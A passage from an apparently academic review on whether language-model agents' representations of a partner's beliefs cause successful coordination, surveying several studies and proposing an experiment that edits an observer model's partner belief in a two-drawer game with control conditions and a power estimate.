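If agents fail because they act on wrong predictions, more accurate predictions should reduce success less. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern. As the robot's accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 27.9% to 37.1%, 43.8% and 49.0%, the loss of success shrank from 7.1 points to 6.6, 5.2 and 2.4. But these are only four results, and accuracy rose because the agents had more information, which could have reduced the loss in other ways. Gemini followed the pattern only loosely, and the Llama models didn't follow it at all. When the agents shared both kinds of information,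 Llama-3.1-70B predicted most accurately but came third in success.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents leave a job undone because they expect their partner to do it. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents probably didn't get in each other's way more. However, the instruction also made the prompt longer and added a description of what the partner could do. The prediction used some of the 250-token response limit, which may have left less room for planning. The experiment made agents say more about their partners but didn't control whether what they said was correct.

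Telling an agent to consider its partner's beliefs may also have no effect. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes. One agent knew which box contained a reward and had to guide the other towards or away from it using movement, gaze, facial expressions and speech. In half of the trials, the informed agent's prompt included an instruction to take the other's beliefs into account. Across 11 vision-language models with at most 15 billion parameters each, the instruction caused no reliable change in behaviour. Most models did not signal clearly towards either box, and the uninformed agents often ignored the signals.

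A system with a purpose-built module for the partner's beliefs succeeded in every condition, so the task is possible. But the system differs from the other models in other ways too, so the module may not be the only reason it succeeded.

### Changing only the partner model

Maisto and colleagues' simulation provides the clearest intervention on partner models. In a control version, they stopped the agents from inferring their partner's goal from its position, but still told them after each trial whether they had succeeded. Success fell sharply, and the agents kept switching between red and blue. In the main version, they sometimes reversed one agent's belief about which button to press, so the other agent's expectations were out of date. The pair then usually needed one or a few trials to agree again.

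Poor partner models cause failure in this simulation, but the researchers had programmed the agents to act on what they inferred about each other. The gap between belief and action in the study by Sobotka and colleagues suggests that a language model may represent its partner correctly but choose on some other basis. Their steering experiments measured the models' choices, not how well a team performed. Zhang, Phi and colleagues measured the outcome in their chasing game, but the activity they removed may not have been a partner model.

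The missing experiment would edit one language model's representation of its partner, keep everything else fixed, and measure how well the pair coordinates. It could use two separate models and a simple game. The partner opens the drawer where it thinks the key is, and both models earn a point if the observer opens the same drawer, wherever the key is. The observer's best choice then depends only on what it expects its partner to do.

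The researchers would stop each episode just before the agents choose, save both networks' states, and continue from that point several times. They would leave some continuations unchanged and, in the others, raise the observer's estimate that its partner favours the right drawer from 0.3 to 0.8. The agents would exchange no more messages, so the edit could not affect the partner.

Suppose the partner opens the right drawer in 80% of continuations. Without the edit, the observer should open the left drawer, and the pair should succeed 20% of the time. With the edit, the observer should open the right drawer, and the pair should succeed 80% of the time. An edit from 0.3 to 0.4 should make no difference, because both values are below this game's threshold of 0.5.

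An edit could also raise the score just by making the observer prefer the right drawer. To rule this out, the researchers could apply the same edit in a second version of the game, where the agents earn a point only if they open *different* drawers.

| Rule | No edit | Edit changes the partner model | Edit only adds a preference for the right drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drawer | Opens left, 20% success | Opens right, 80% | Opens right, 80% |
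| Different drawers | Opens right, 20% success | Opens left, 80% | Opens right, 20% |

Only a change to the partner model should improve the score under both rules.

The edit should also leave the observer's own belief about the key unchanged. This may be difficult, because first- and second-order beliefs shared part of their storage in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers could use a separate probe to check whether the observer's own belief changed. They could also edit that belief deliberately. If this changed the observer's choices as much as editing its model of the partner did, the observer would probably be projecting its own belief onto the partner. A random edit of the same size would show how much any disturbance affects the score.

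An edit probably won't work every time. If it changed the observer's choice in one episode out of five, success would rise from 20% to 32%, and the researchers would need about 200 episodes per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also edit correct partner models to make them wrong, to see whether this causes failures as reliably as correcting wrong models prevents them.

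If the edit works in this game, the researchers could let the agents keep talking after it. This would be closer to real joint work, but the partner could change its beliefs in response to the edited observer, so an edit that was accurate at first could be wrong a few messages later. The researchers would therefore have to read both agents' internal states again before the agents choose.
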